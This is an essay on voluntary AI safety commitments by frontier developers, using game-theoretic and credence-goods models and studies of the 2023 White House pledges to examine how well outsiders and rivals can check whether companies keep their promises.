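# Voluntary AI safety commitments when compliance is hard to observe

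## What a voluntary safety commitment is, and why it matters who can check it

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to act in a way the law does not require. For example, a developer might promise that before selling any new model, it will let outside experts test how useful the model is for making biological weapons. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Leading companies made a set of them to the White House in July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The EU's AI Act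 and California's SB 53 now require developers to disclose certain safety information, but anything a company promises beyond those duties remains voluntary.

Genuine compliance means doing what the company promised, even when it is expensive or inconvenient. The developer in the example pays the outside testers, gives them enough time with the model, and delays the release if they find something bad. Symbolic compliance means taking credit for a promise while doing little or nothing of what it requires. The same developer could give the testers two days with an early version of the model, then announce that external testing had taken place in a press release that might be identical to one issued after genuine compliance.

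Observability is how well others can tell what a company has actually done. It is imperfect when they have only unreliable or late evidence, such as a leak six months after a release revealing that the developer cut its testing short.

Two groups have reason to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. The first is its audience, meaning the customers, regulators, investors and members of the public who reward a company they believe to be safe. If they cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, they cannot reward the careful ones. This is the audience problem. The second group is the company's rivals. Many developers would accept a slower pace if they knew that their competitors were accepting it too, but if they cannot find out, this conditional restraint breaks down. This is the rival problem. Either problem can occur without the other. A developer with no competitors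 could still mislead its customers, and two developers could still want to know whether the other was neglecting safety even if their customers did not care about it. The remedies also differ, since a confidential report to a regulator may reassure the regulator but not the company's rivals.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework on its website. Developers also commonly release each model with a "system card" that reports the results of pre-release tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but that the methods behind those evaluations are poorly described and hard to reproduce. When people test a model by attacking it to find its weak points, the results depend on who the attackers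 are, what instructions they get and how many rounds they have. Without these details, readers of a system card often can't tell how thorough the testing was.

Other practices are hard to observe even for experts, such as the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the share of computing power that a company gives to safety work. A developer could promise a fixed share, deliver half of it, and leave no public trace of the shortfall. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list the allocation of computing power as part of the non-public information that a serious auditor would need, along with governance records and interviews with staff. They also concede that companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential. A full public account of how a developer guards its weights would help people trying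 to steal them.

Safety commitments are hardest to check when they cover models a company has not released. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Some dangerous systems may only ever run inside the company. Testing the public product reveals little about these models. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, let alone whether the company is keeping its promises about it.

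Verification could narrow these gaps. It means that someone other than the company checks whether the company has kept a promise. A check by an outside body is a third-party audit, regardless of who chooses or pays the auditor. As of February 2026, there were no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) observes that the 2023 promises to the White House came with no mechanism for monitoring them.

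### When the audience cannot tell who is careful

The classic account of this problem is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which is about used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, but the buyer does not. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") must therefore sell at the same price, and at that price the owners of good cars would rather keep them.

In a simple model, this can stop trade entirely. Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Nobody buys at any price, although with full information trade would benefit both sides.

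Car owners in this model can't change the quality of what they sell, whereas AI developers choose theirs. Akerlof also covers sellers who choose their quality. When buyers judge by an average, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, which gives each seller a reason to offer something worse.

In a made-up example, ten developers have promised thorough testing, which costs each of them 4. The audience will pay a premium of 10 to a company it knows is keeping the promise. It knows how many of the ten are testing but not which ones, so it pays them all the average premium. If all ten test, each earns 10 − 4 = 6. If one stops, the premium drops to 9 for everybody. The company that stopped then earns 9, a gain of 3, while the other nine earn 5 each, a combined loss of 9. Economists call this free-riding, because the company that stopped still benefits from the industry's good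 name without paying its share to maintain it.

The other companies have the same incentive to stop testing, so in the end none of them tests and the premium is gone. A single company that resumed testing would pay 4 to raise the premium by 1. The industry is therefore in equilibrium, meaning that no company can gain by changing only its own choice, even though all ten earned more when they all tested.

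The number of companies matters. With only two developers, a company that stopped testing would lose 5 in premium to save 4, so both would keep testing. Frontier AI has few leading companies, which is mildly encouraging, but this reasoning holds only if the audience notices when the average slips. If it doesn't, a company loses no premium by stopping, however many companies there are.

Brundage and colleagues see this danger in the market for frontier AI, where careful developers bear higher safety costs and "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense." *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which simulates a lemons market for AI assistants, argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if the low-accuracy labels reliably flag the bad systems. Unlike accuracy, however, much of what developers promise about safety can't be measured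 from outside.

Used cars are also an easy case because the buyer of a lemon soon finds out. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. The term extended an older classification, which distinguished goods that buyers can judge before paying from goods they can judge only after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Economists use "credence good" in two senses. In one, buyers do not know what they need, as with a car repair. In the other, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether the seller supplied it, because the quality lies in how the seller made the product. Examples include organic food and tuna from boats that avoid harming dolphins.

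AI safety is like organic food in that customers can't judge it by using the product. They can tell whether a chatbot's answers are useful, but the answers will be just as useful if the developer guarded its weights poorly or skipped half of its tests. A year without accidents is also weak evidence of care where the feared accidents are rare. Relying on failures to identify careless companies is a poor plan because some of those failures could be irreversible.

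*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) recounts Darby and Karni's argument that when the same party diagnoses a fault and sells the cure, as in car repair, it persistently tends to prescribe too much. An AI developer also diagnoses its own model and decides on the treatment, but it is likely to miss faults and prescribe too little, especially when it is in a hurry, because it has to spend its own money and time on the treatment.

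### When rivals cannot tell who is holding back

Suppose now that the audience plays no part and two developers, A and B, have each promised to test for three months before every release. A company that skips the tests reaches the market first. The table gives each company's payoff in invented units, with A's first.

| | B tests in full | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
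| **A cuts testing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests in full, A gets 5 by cutting and 3 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by testing. A does better by cutting either way, and so does B, so both cut and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing in full. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both companies to cut.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind in the race, which gives them reason to cut theirs too. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety effort because its rivals have lowered theirs or may have. For example, one developer might cut its testing from three months to two, a second might match it, and a third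 might go to six weeks because it expects the others to, even if neither has.

In a single round of the game above, seeing the rival would change nothing, because A gains by cutting testing even when it knows that B is testing. Observability matters when the companies face the same choice with each new model, because each can then adopt the rule "we test in full as long as you did last time." A company that cuts testing gains 2 on the current model (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 on every model after that (1 instead of 3) once its rival responds in kind. This gives each company a strong reason to keep testing, but only if its rival would find out about a cut. If B cannot see what A did, it cannot punish A for cutting, and because B knows this, it has little reason to trust A in the first place. How likely detection must be for the threat to work depends on the payoffs and on how much the companies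 care about later rounds. False signs of cheating also do harm, because they can set off retaliation against a company that kept its word.

Observability matters even in a single round if the temptation is weaker. Say that the prospect of lawsuits brings the payoff from cutting alone down from 5 to 2. A now prefers to test if B tests (3 against 2) and to cut if B cuts (1 against 0). Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B's testing in full. By the rule that Askell and colleagues use, A should test when

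3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

which comes to *p* > 1/2. Two companies that would both rather test will both cut if each is only 45 per cent sure of the other. Evidence of what the rival is really doing could rescue them, and a press release that the rival would have issued in any case could not.

The table simplifies the problem. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that safety effort comes in degrees, that a company may underinvest in it unintentionally, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. Their analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If latecomers can do as well by learning from the leader, there is less pressure to race.

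### The case for trusting companies without formal checks

Companies have reasons to keep safety commitments even when no one inspects them. Customers who prefer safe products will pay less for unsafe ones, and a scandal damages a company's reputation. Drug makers, like AI companies, compete to be first, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug makers bear the cost of their failures.

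*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, adds two legal arguments. A company that makes a public promise knows that governments are watching and may legislate if it goes back on its word. And when courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a pledge can become the standard for judging companies that lag behind. Aviation rules developed partly this way, from standards that airlines first adopted voluntarily. Wildeford still expects that AI will need stronger measures soon.

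Insurers might do some of the checking, since they have a reason to ask how a developer operates if they cover its losses. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have so far excluded AI-related harms altogether because the risks are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood.

Dulleck and colleagues tested some of these forces in a laboratory experiment in which 936 people traded a credence good similar to car repair. Liability, which in the experiment meant that sellers had to supply a quality sufficient for the buyer's need, made a crucial difference. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. This is evidence against relying on reputation, but it is limited because each buyer knew only their own history with a seller, while journalists and researchers pool what they learn about real companies. The experiment also overstates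 how well liability law works in practice. Its rule made it impossible for sellers to supply too little, whereas a real plaintiff has to trace the harm to something the company did, often without access to its records.

Unlike outsiders, employees can see what happens inside a company. After employees protested in 2018, Google said that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that pledge in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Employees had helped win the pledge but could not make Google keep it, although the reversal was public. A secret breach is harder to challenge, because outsiders cannot react until someone who knows about it takes the risk of speaking out. Some governance frameworks now include protection for whistleblowers because so much AI development happens out of public view.

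## The 2023 White House AI commitments: what outsiders could see

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

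The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is three pages long. On safety, the companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and to share what they learn about risks with one another and with governments. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by their own staff, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The last four promises, on public trust, were to mark AI-generated audio and images as such, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

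Parts of the text are quite specific. For example, red-teaming has to give significant attention to whether a model can copy itself, and only people whose job requires it should have access to the weights. Other parts are so loose that almost anything would satisfy them, such as the line in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams." The parts that mention particular models originally applied only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, so a company with a weaker model could argue that much of the text did not apply to it. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

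The promises have no monitor, carry no penalties and set no date by which a company must show what it has done. Only the promise about public reports requires companies to publish anything regularly. The main pressure on the companies was the prospect of legislation. According to the text, the promises are a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intend to keep them until regulation on the same issues comes into force. The prospect of legislation depended on who was in government. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that she expected "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest." Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

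### Scoring 16 companies from their own documents

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani made the first comprehensive attempt to find out what the companies had done, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of them scored every indicator independently, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

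OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent (4 points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3 per cent, according to both the results section of the version in the October 2025 conference proceedings and the 480 individual scores. The abstracts of the paper's different versions give 52, 53 or 54 per cent.

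The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77), Microsoft (73), Amazon and Meta (67 each). They averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Forum membership was enough to earn two of the points for sharing information, worth about 7 percentage points, so it explains only a small part of the gap.

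The averages for the eight promises differ even more widely.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 4 | 55% |
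| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92 per cent average is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that had no models that produce audio or images. The eight companies that did have such models still averaged 84 per cent.

The paper reports an average score of 17 per cent for protecting model weights, with 11 companies at zero. But in its full table of scores, Palantir gets all three points by default because it does not seem to develop frontier models. Including those points raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies at zero. Either way, no company earned all three points based on its own documents.

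### What a zero means

A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the search found no such evidence. A zero could therefore mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept it and published nothing about it.

One of the three indicators for model weights is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who plans to copy the weights. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all scored zero, although Wang and colleagues note that they sell security services of this kind to customers. At least one of them probably uses such methods internally, but none had clearly said in public that it used them to protect its own AI. Only Anthropic earned the point, because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Wang and colleagues could not check how well that programme works,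 or whether IBM has a better one. IBM could raise its score just by publishing a description of any programme it already has, which would not make its models safer.

A score of 1 can mislead too. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, largely because of the system card for its o1 model. A few months earlier, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the *Post*. The report concerns a different model, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's score. But the study's method would have excluded it anyway, because the authors thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores through what they publish.

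A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some promises than for others. A company has little reason to hide a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because outsiders won't send reports to a scheme they haven't heard of. Eight companies scored zero on this promise, and for most of them the most likely explanation is that they had no bug bounty for their AI models.

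The average of 34 per cent is still a little harsh. Under the White House text, companies were to either set up a new bounty or include AI in an existing one, but the study scored these as two separate indicators. Inflection started a new scheme but lost the second point because it had no older scheme to extend. If either step were enough, the average would be 50 per cent. But a scheme can satisfy the text without achieving much. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies."

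Vague wording made scoring difficult throughout. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and Wang and colleagues cite the promises' ambiguity as a core reason. "Protecting children" was one of the hardest to interpret. Meta earned that point for working with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although the encryption on its platforms prevents such abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against the promise, and they came to doubt whether promises this general mean anything.

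### The case for secrecy

Companies can object that they mostly promised to take certain actions and never agreed to publish proof. The objection is strongest for security, where full disclosure would help thieves. Companies may also lack the authority to reveal information they have shared with governments or each other.

Wang and colleagues accept the point about security, but note that for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn credit. Other companies could probably disclose as much without putting their weights at risk. They also think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and high-profile and the companies say they support transparency.

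This answer is good when the missing information is basic, such as whether a company restricts access to its weights at all. It is less convincing for details that would show whether the restrictions work, because a thief would want them too. An inspector could check those details and keep them confidential, but the 2023 commitments did not provide for one.

### Whether the promises changed anything

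Even a complete record of what the companies did would not show that they did it because of the promises. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so its results have no comparison. Its search for company actions went back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Two of Meta's 20 points are based on documents from 2022, one about a university partnership on climate change and the other about a free course on deep learning, so Meta was evidently doing both before it signed.

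All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but they would want to tell customers about that anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. An extra two months seems too short to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched what the first group was already doing.

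*MIT Technology Review* reached a similar conclusion in July 2024, after asking the first seven signatories what they had done and hearing back from six. Companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking than before. But it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*

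Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each promise within, say, six months of making it, partly to show what they did that they would not have done without it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions. Such reports would make outsiders' work easier, though a company's account of what it would have done without a promise is about as hard to check as the promise itself.

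### What the companies said when asked

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies to ask how they were keeping their promises under the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord. Twenty-seven companies signed the accord in Munich in February 2024, pledging to combat deceptive AI content in elections. The resulting review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rates companies only on the accord, but it had the same problem as the study of the White House commitments.

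Twelve of the 27 companies replied. The Brennan Center also used companies' answers to a US senator and progress reports on the accord's website. Across these three sources, companies that responded covered about two-thirds of the accord's eight commitments on average. Some answers had little content. X, the social media platform, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but described no specific actions. Google gave more detail, including a contribution of €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers. The reviewers took all such claims at face value because they could not verify them. They concluded that many companies had been able to enjoy the goodwill from signing the accord without having to account for what they did afterwards. They recommended independent audits, paid for from a fund to which all signatories would contribute.

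The replies about the White House commitments show that a company can appear to answer while revealing little. The Brennan Center had asked for specific actions under each numbered commitment, but Amazon (2025) sent a general statement. It described red-teaming with outside companies on biological and other weapons risks, and invisible watermarks in its images and videos. On security, it explained how Amazon encrypts customers' data, but not how it protects its own model weights.

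Google's reply went through the promises one by one. On model weights, Google wrote that it trains and stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework, but it did not mention a programme to detect insider threats. For two other promises, Google cited newer pledges as evidence that it was keeping them. It listed its signing of the Seoul commitments in 2024 under the promise to share information, and the elections accord under the promise to mark AI-generated content.

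Scores for openness have since fallen. *They asked for regulation*, a blog post from Controlplane Labs, reports that the average on the Foundation Model Transparency Index dropped from 58 to 41 out of 100 in a year, and that the share of companies submitting their own reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The index covers much more than the White House promises, and its average can also move when the questions or the list of companies change. But if companies are publishing less, a repeat of the 2024 scoring would produce more zeros even if their safety practices had not changed.

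## How likely detection must be before keeping a promise pays

The White House commitments had no monitor and no penalties, so a company that broke one had little to fear. A simple model can illustrate how much checking it would take to change that. The model assumes that companies care only about profit, and its numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of profit. It helps show which quantities matter and how they trade off.

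### Six companies with one reputation

Suppose six companies sign a safety promise that costs each of them 10 to keep. As in the earlier example of ten developers, the audience sees only the industry's average conduct, and it pays each company 30 times the share of signatories that comply. If all six comply, each earns 30 − 10 = 20. A company that stops alone earns 30 × 5/6 = 25, so free-riding again leads all six to stop and earn nothing.

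In general, if *n* companies share a reputation worth *R* to each of them, a company that stops complying loses *R*/*n*. Complying is worthwhile only if *R*/*n* is at least the cost *c*, so in this example a pledge can have at most three signatories. Adding signatories may make a pledge look more impressive, but it weakens every company's reason to keep it. With 16 signatories, as the White House commitments eventually had, the shared reputation would have to be worth at least 16 times the cost of compliance to each company. The unchecked pledges of American chemical makers and power companies are a real-world test of this reasoning.

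### Catching companies one at a time

Now suppose that the audience can sometimes catch an individual company that breaks its promise. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance of catching such a company in a given period. A company that gets caught loses its reward *R* = 30 and incurs a penalty *F*, such as a fine or a cancelled contract.

A company that complies earns *R* − *c*. A company that breaks its promise keeps *R* if nobody notices and pays *F* if somebody does, so on average it earns (1 − *d*)*R* − *dF*, which equals *R* − *d*(*R* + *F*). Complying therefore pays when

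*d*(*R* + *F*) ≥ *c*, or *d* ≥ *c*/(*R* + *F*).

With no penalty beyond the lost reward, *d* must be at least 10/30, or one in three. A penalty of 20 lowers the threshold to 10/50, or one in five.

At that threshold, a company that breaks its promise anyway goes undetected four times out of five. The threat of detection deters only companies that know the odds and act on them. The same detection rate may be much too low to stop a reckless company, which is dangerous where a single breach could be disastrous.

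A bigger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* recounts the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that when detection is expensive, a regulator should set fines as high as possible and inspect less. In the model, a fine of 970 would lower the detection threshold to one in a hundred. But Malik added in 1990 that violators can spend money to avoid detection, and a huge fine gives them more reason to do so.

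Regulators can also make small fines more effective by tracking each firm's compliance. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe a model by Harrington in which an agency adjusts its inspections and expected penalties to each firm's past performance. A firm may then comply even though compliance costs more than the expected penalty in any single period.

### The cost of accusing honest companies

Checks can also go wrong in the other direction. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that the audience wrongly concludes that a company has broken its promise. A company that complies now earns *R* − *c* − *f*(*R* + *F*) on average, so complying pays when

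(*d* − *f*)(*R* + *F*) ≥ *c*.

Suppose *R* + *F* = 50 and *d* = 0.4. If *f* is 0.1, the left side is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so companies comply. If *f* is 0.25, the left side is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, so they don't. The audience is equally likely to catch a cheating company in both cases, but in the second an honest company is so likely to suffer anyway that it does better by cheating.

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat an inspection as an extension of a statistical test. A stricter standard usually catches more violators but also accuses more innocent parties. Suppose an auditor starts acting on weaker evidence, which raises the chance of catching a violator (*d*) from 0.4 to 0.5 and the chance of accusing a compliant company (*f*) from 0.1 to 0.35. The gap between *d* and *f* halves to 0.15, and companies stop complying.

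When signing is voluntary, false alarms also limit how large the fine can be. A company that signs and complies earns 20 − *f*(*R* + *F*), and it would rather not sign if that is less than zero. At *f* = 0.1, this caps *R* + *F* at 200 and the fine at 170. With these numbers, this limit and the condition for compliance together require *d* to be at least one and a half times *f*, however large the fine. Becker's advice to raise fines and inspect less therefore has a limit for voluntary commitments, because companies can stay out of a scheme that would punish them by mistake.

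### Inspectors who choose when to look

So far *d* has been a fixed number, but in practice someone has to decide whether to inspect, and inspections cost money. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s in connection with arms control, according to Avenhaus and colleagues.

Suppose that an inspection costs the inspector 2 and always reveals any breach, and that finding one earns the inspector 20 in credit. The company's numbers are still *c* = 10 and *R* + *F* = 50. If the inspector always inspected, the company would always comply, and the inspections would be a waste. If the inspector never inspected, the company would always cheat, and an inspection would be well worth making. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The inspector inspects with probability 10/50, or one in five, which leaves the company indifferent between complying and cheating. The company cheats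 with probability 2/20, or one in ten, which leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

Raising the penalty until *R* + *F* = 100 halves the inspection rate to one in ten, but the company still cheats one time in ten, because its cheating rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. The sociologist Rauhut likewise concludes that heavier punishment for crime reduces inspections without changing the crime rate. Cheating in this game falls only if inspections become cheaper or finding a breach earns the inspector more credit. If that credit doubles to 40, the company cheats one time in twenty.

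The result depends on who gets the fine. If the inspector keeps it, a larger fine makes inspecting more attractive and cheating rarer. In *Encouraging compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested an inspection game in which theory predicts that fines deter cheating and that bonuses for compliance encourage cheating. Fines did deter cheating in the experiment, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

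An inspector often has fewer inspections than there are chances to cheat. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) derives the best way to spread them out. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for four model releases, and the penalty for a breach equals the gain from getting away with it. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect the first release with probability 1/5. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 for the second release, 1/3 for the third and 1 for the fourth. The inspector would not know how many breaches the company plans or whether it has already got away with one, but these probabilities are the same in every case.

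The inspector does even better by committing in advance to announced odds of inspection while keeping the dates secret. In von Stengel's model, the company then complies as long as an inspection remains. But it can count the inspector's visits, and after the last one it no longer risks being caught. A developer that knows its only audit of the year is over would be in the same position.

### Rivals who meet again

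Even without a fine, rivals can punish a company by giving up their own restraint, as in the earlier example of two developers who test for three months. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain of 4, twice as much as in that example. If the rival finds out, cooperation ends and the cheat loses 2 in every later period, where a period is one generation of models.

How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of one unit of profit next period. A developer may discount the future because it is impatient, or because it thinks the race may be over before the next period. Losing 2 in every period from the next one onwards costs

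2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ + … = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

in today's terms. The company suffers this loss only if its rival catches it, so keeping the promise pays when *d* × 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4, or

*d* ≥ 2(1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

At a discount factor of 0.9, a detection probability of 0.22 is enough to deter cheating, but at 0.7 it has to be 0.86. At 0.6, the formula gives 1.33, so even certain detection would not stop a company from cheating. A developer that expects the next model to settle the race has little future cooperation to lose, however good the monitoring is.

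False alarms make the threat weaker. Suppose that both companies watch for a single warning sign, which appears with probability *d* if one of them cheats and *f* if neither does, and that one alarm ends cooperation for good. Let *V* be the value of continuing cooperation over having none. It brings 2 now and survives to the next period with probability 1 − *f*, so *V* = 2 + *δ*(1 − *f*)*V*, which gives

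*V* = 2/(1 − *δ*(1 − *f*)).

Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from *f* to *d*, which costs the company *δ*(*d* − *f*)*V*. Setting this against the gain of 4 gives the condition

*d* ≥ 2(1 − *δ*)/*δ* + 3*f*.

Each percentage point of false alarms therefore adds three points to the detection probability that the companies need. One point is needed because honest companies also set off alarms. The other two are needed because cooperation that is likely to collapse by accident is worth less, so a company loses less by cheating.

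| Discount factor | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | impossible |
| 0.6 | impossible | impossible |

The speed of detection also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when the risk is moderate, developers can sustain a slower pace together only if the detection lag is below a certain limit. Monitoring costs are another constraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries. The pause can hold only if each country gains at least as much from it as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter secret cheating. In the model above, cooperation is worth 2 per period to each company, so neither would pay more than that for monitoring.

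### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Ending cooperation for good over an alarm that may be false seems wasteful. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem among companies that conspire to keep prices high. Each company agrees to limit its output but cannot see how much the others produce. It sees only the market price, which falls when a company overproduces and also when demand is weak.

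The companies agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. A company that overproduces earns more today but makes this punishment, and the lower profits it brings, more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the punishment are right, the two effects balance and no company overproduces.

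Nobody cheats in the model, so weak demand causes every punishment. The companies can work this out, because they know one another's costs and incentives. They punish anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if low prices went unpunished. Green and Porter think that American rail freight in the 1880s worked roughly like this. In their example, which uses numbers close to Porter's estimates for the railways, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

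The same approach can preserve some cooperation between the two AI developers. With a discount factor of 0.9, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection probability of 0.5, a punishment of ten periods is enough to prevent cheating, but nine is too short. The developers then cooperate about two-thirds of the time in the long run, whereas under permanent punishment the first false alarm, after 20 periods on average, would end cooperation for ever. The value of continuing cooperation rises from 13.8 under permanent punishment to 15.5, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms. However, a temporary punishment deters cheating less than a permanent one, so it requires better detection.

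People may be less forgiving in practice. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory and a rival one. Monitoring was key to helping participants collude, and their behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

There are also two reasons to be careful about applying the theory to AI safety. A price war at least benefits customers, while developers who punish each other by cutting safety tests put the public at risk. AI developers also know much less about each other than the companies in Green and Porter's model do. If one developer appeared to have broken its promise, the others could not be sure that it was a false alarm, and they might permanently lose trust.

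### A race that somebody wins

Repeated punishment doesn't help if the race ends before the punishment can take effect. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model two developers racing for a prize, *B*, that is much larger than anything they earn along the way. The first to complete *W* steps wins the prize, and developers who tie share it. Each round, a safe developer pays a cost and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes *s* steps (*s* > 1). A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

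Han and colleagues measure success by earnings per round, so it is better to win the same prize sooner. If both developers are safe, each earns *B*/2*W* per round. If both are unsafe, they finish *s* times as fast and each earns *sB*/2*W*, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both do better by being safe if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether they will choose safety is a separate matter. In the model, a population of 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. To see which behaviour is favoured, suppose that a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer earns *B*/2*W* against a safe rival and loses the prize to an unsafe one. An unsafe developer expects (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Adding up each side, safety wins if 1/2 > (1 − *p*)(3*s*/2), or

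*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes developers 50 per cent faster (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk of disaster is between them, all developers would be better off if everyone acted safely, but the unsafe ones win and the others copy them. Above 0.78, developers act safely because of the danger to themselves. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a race is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins.

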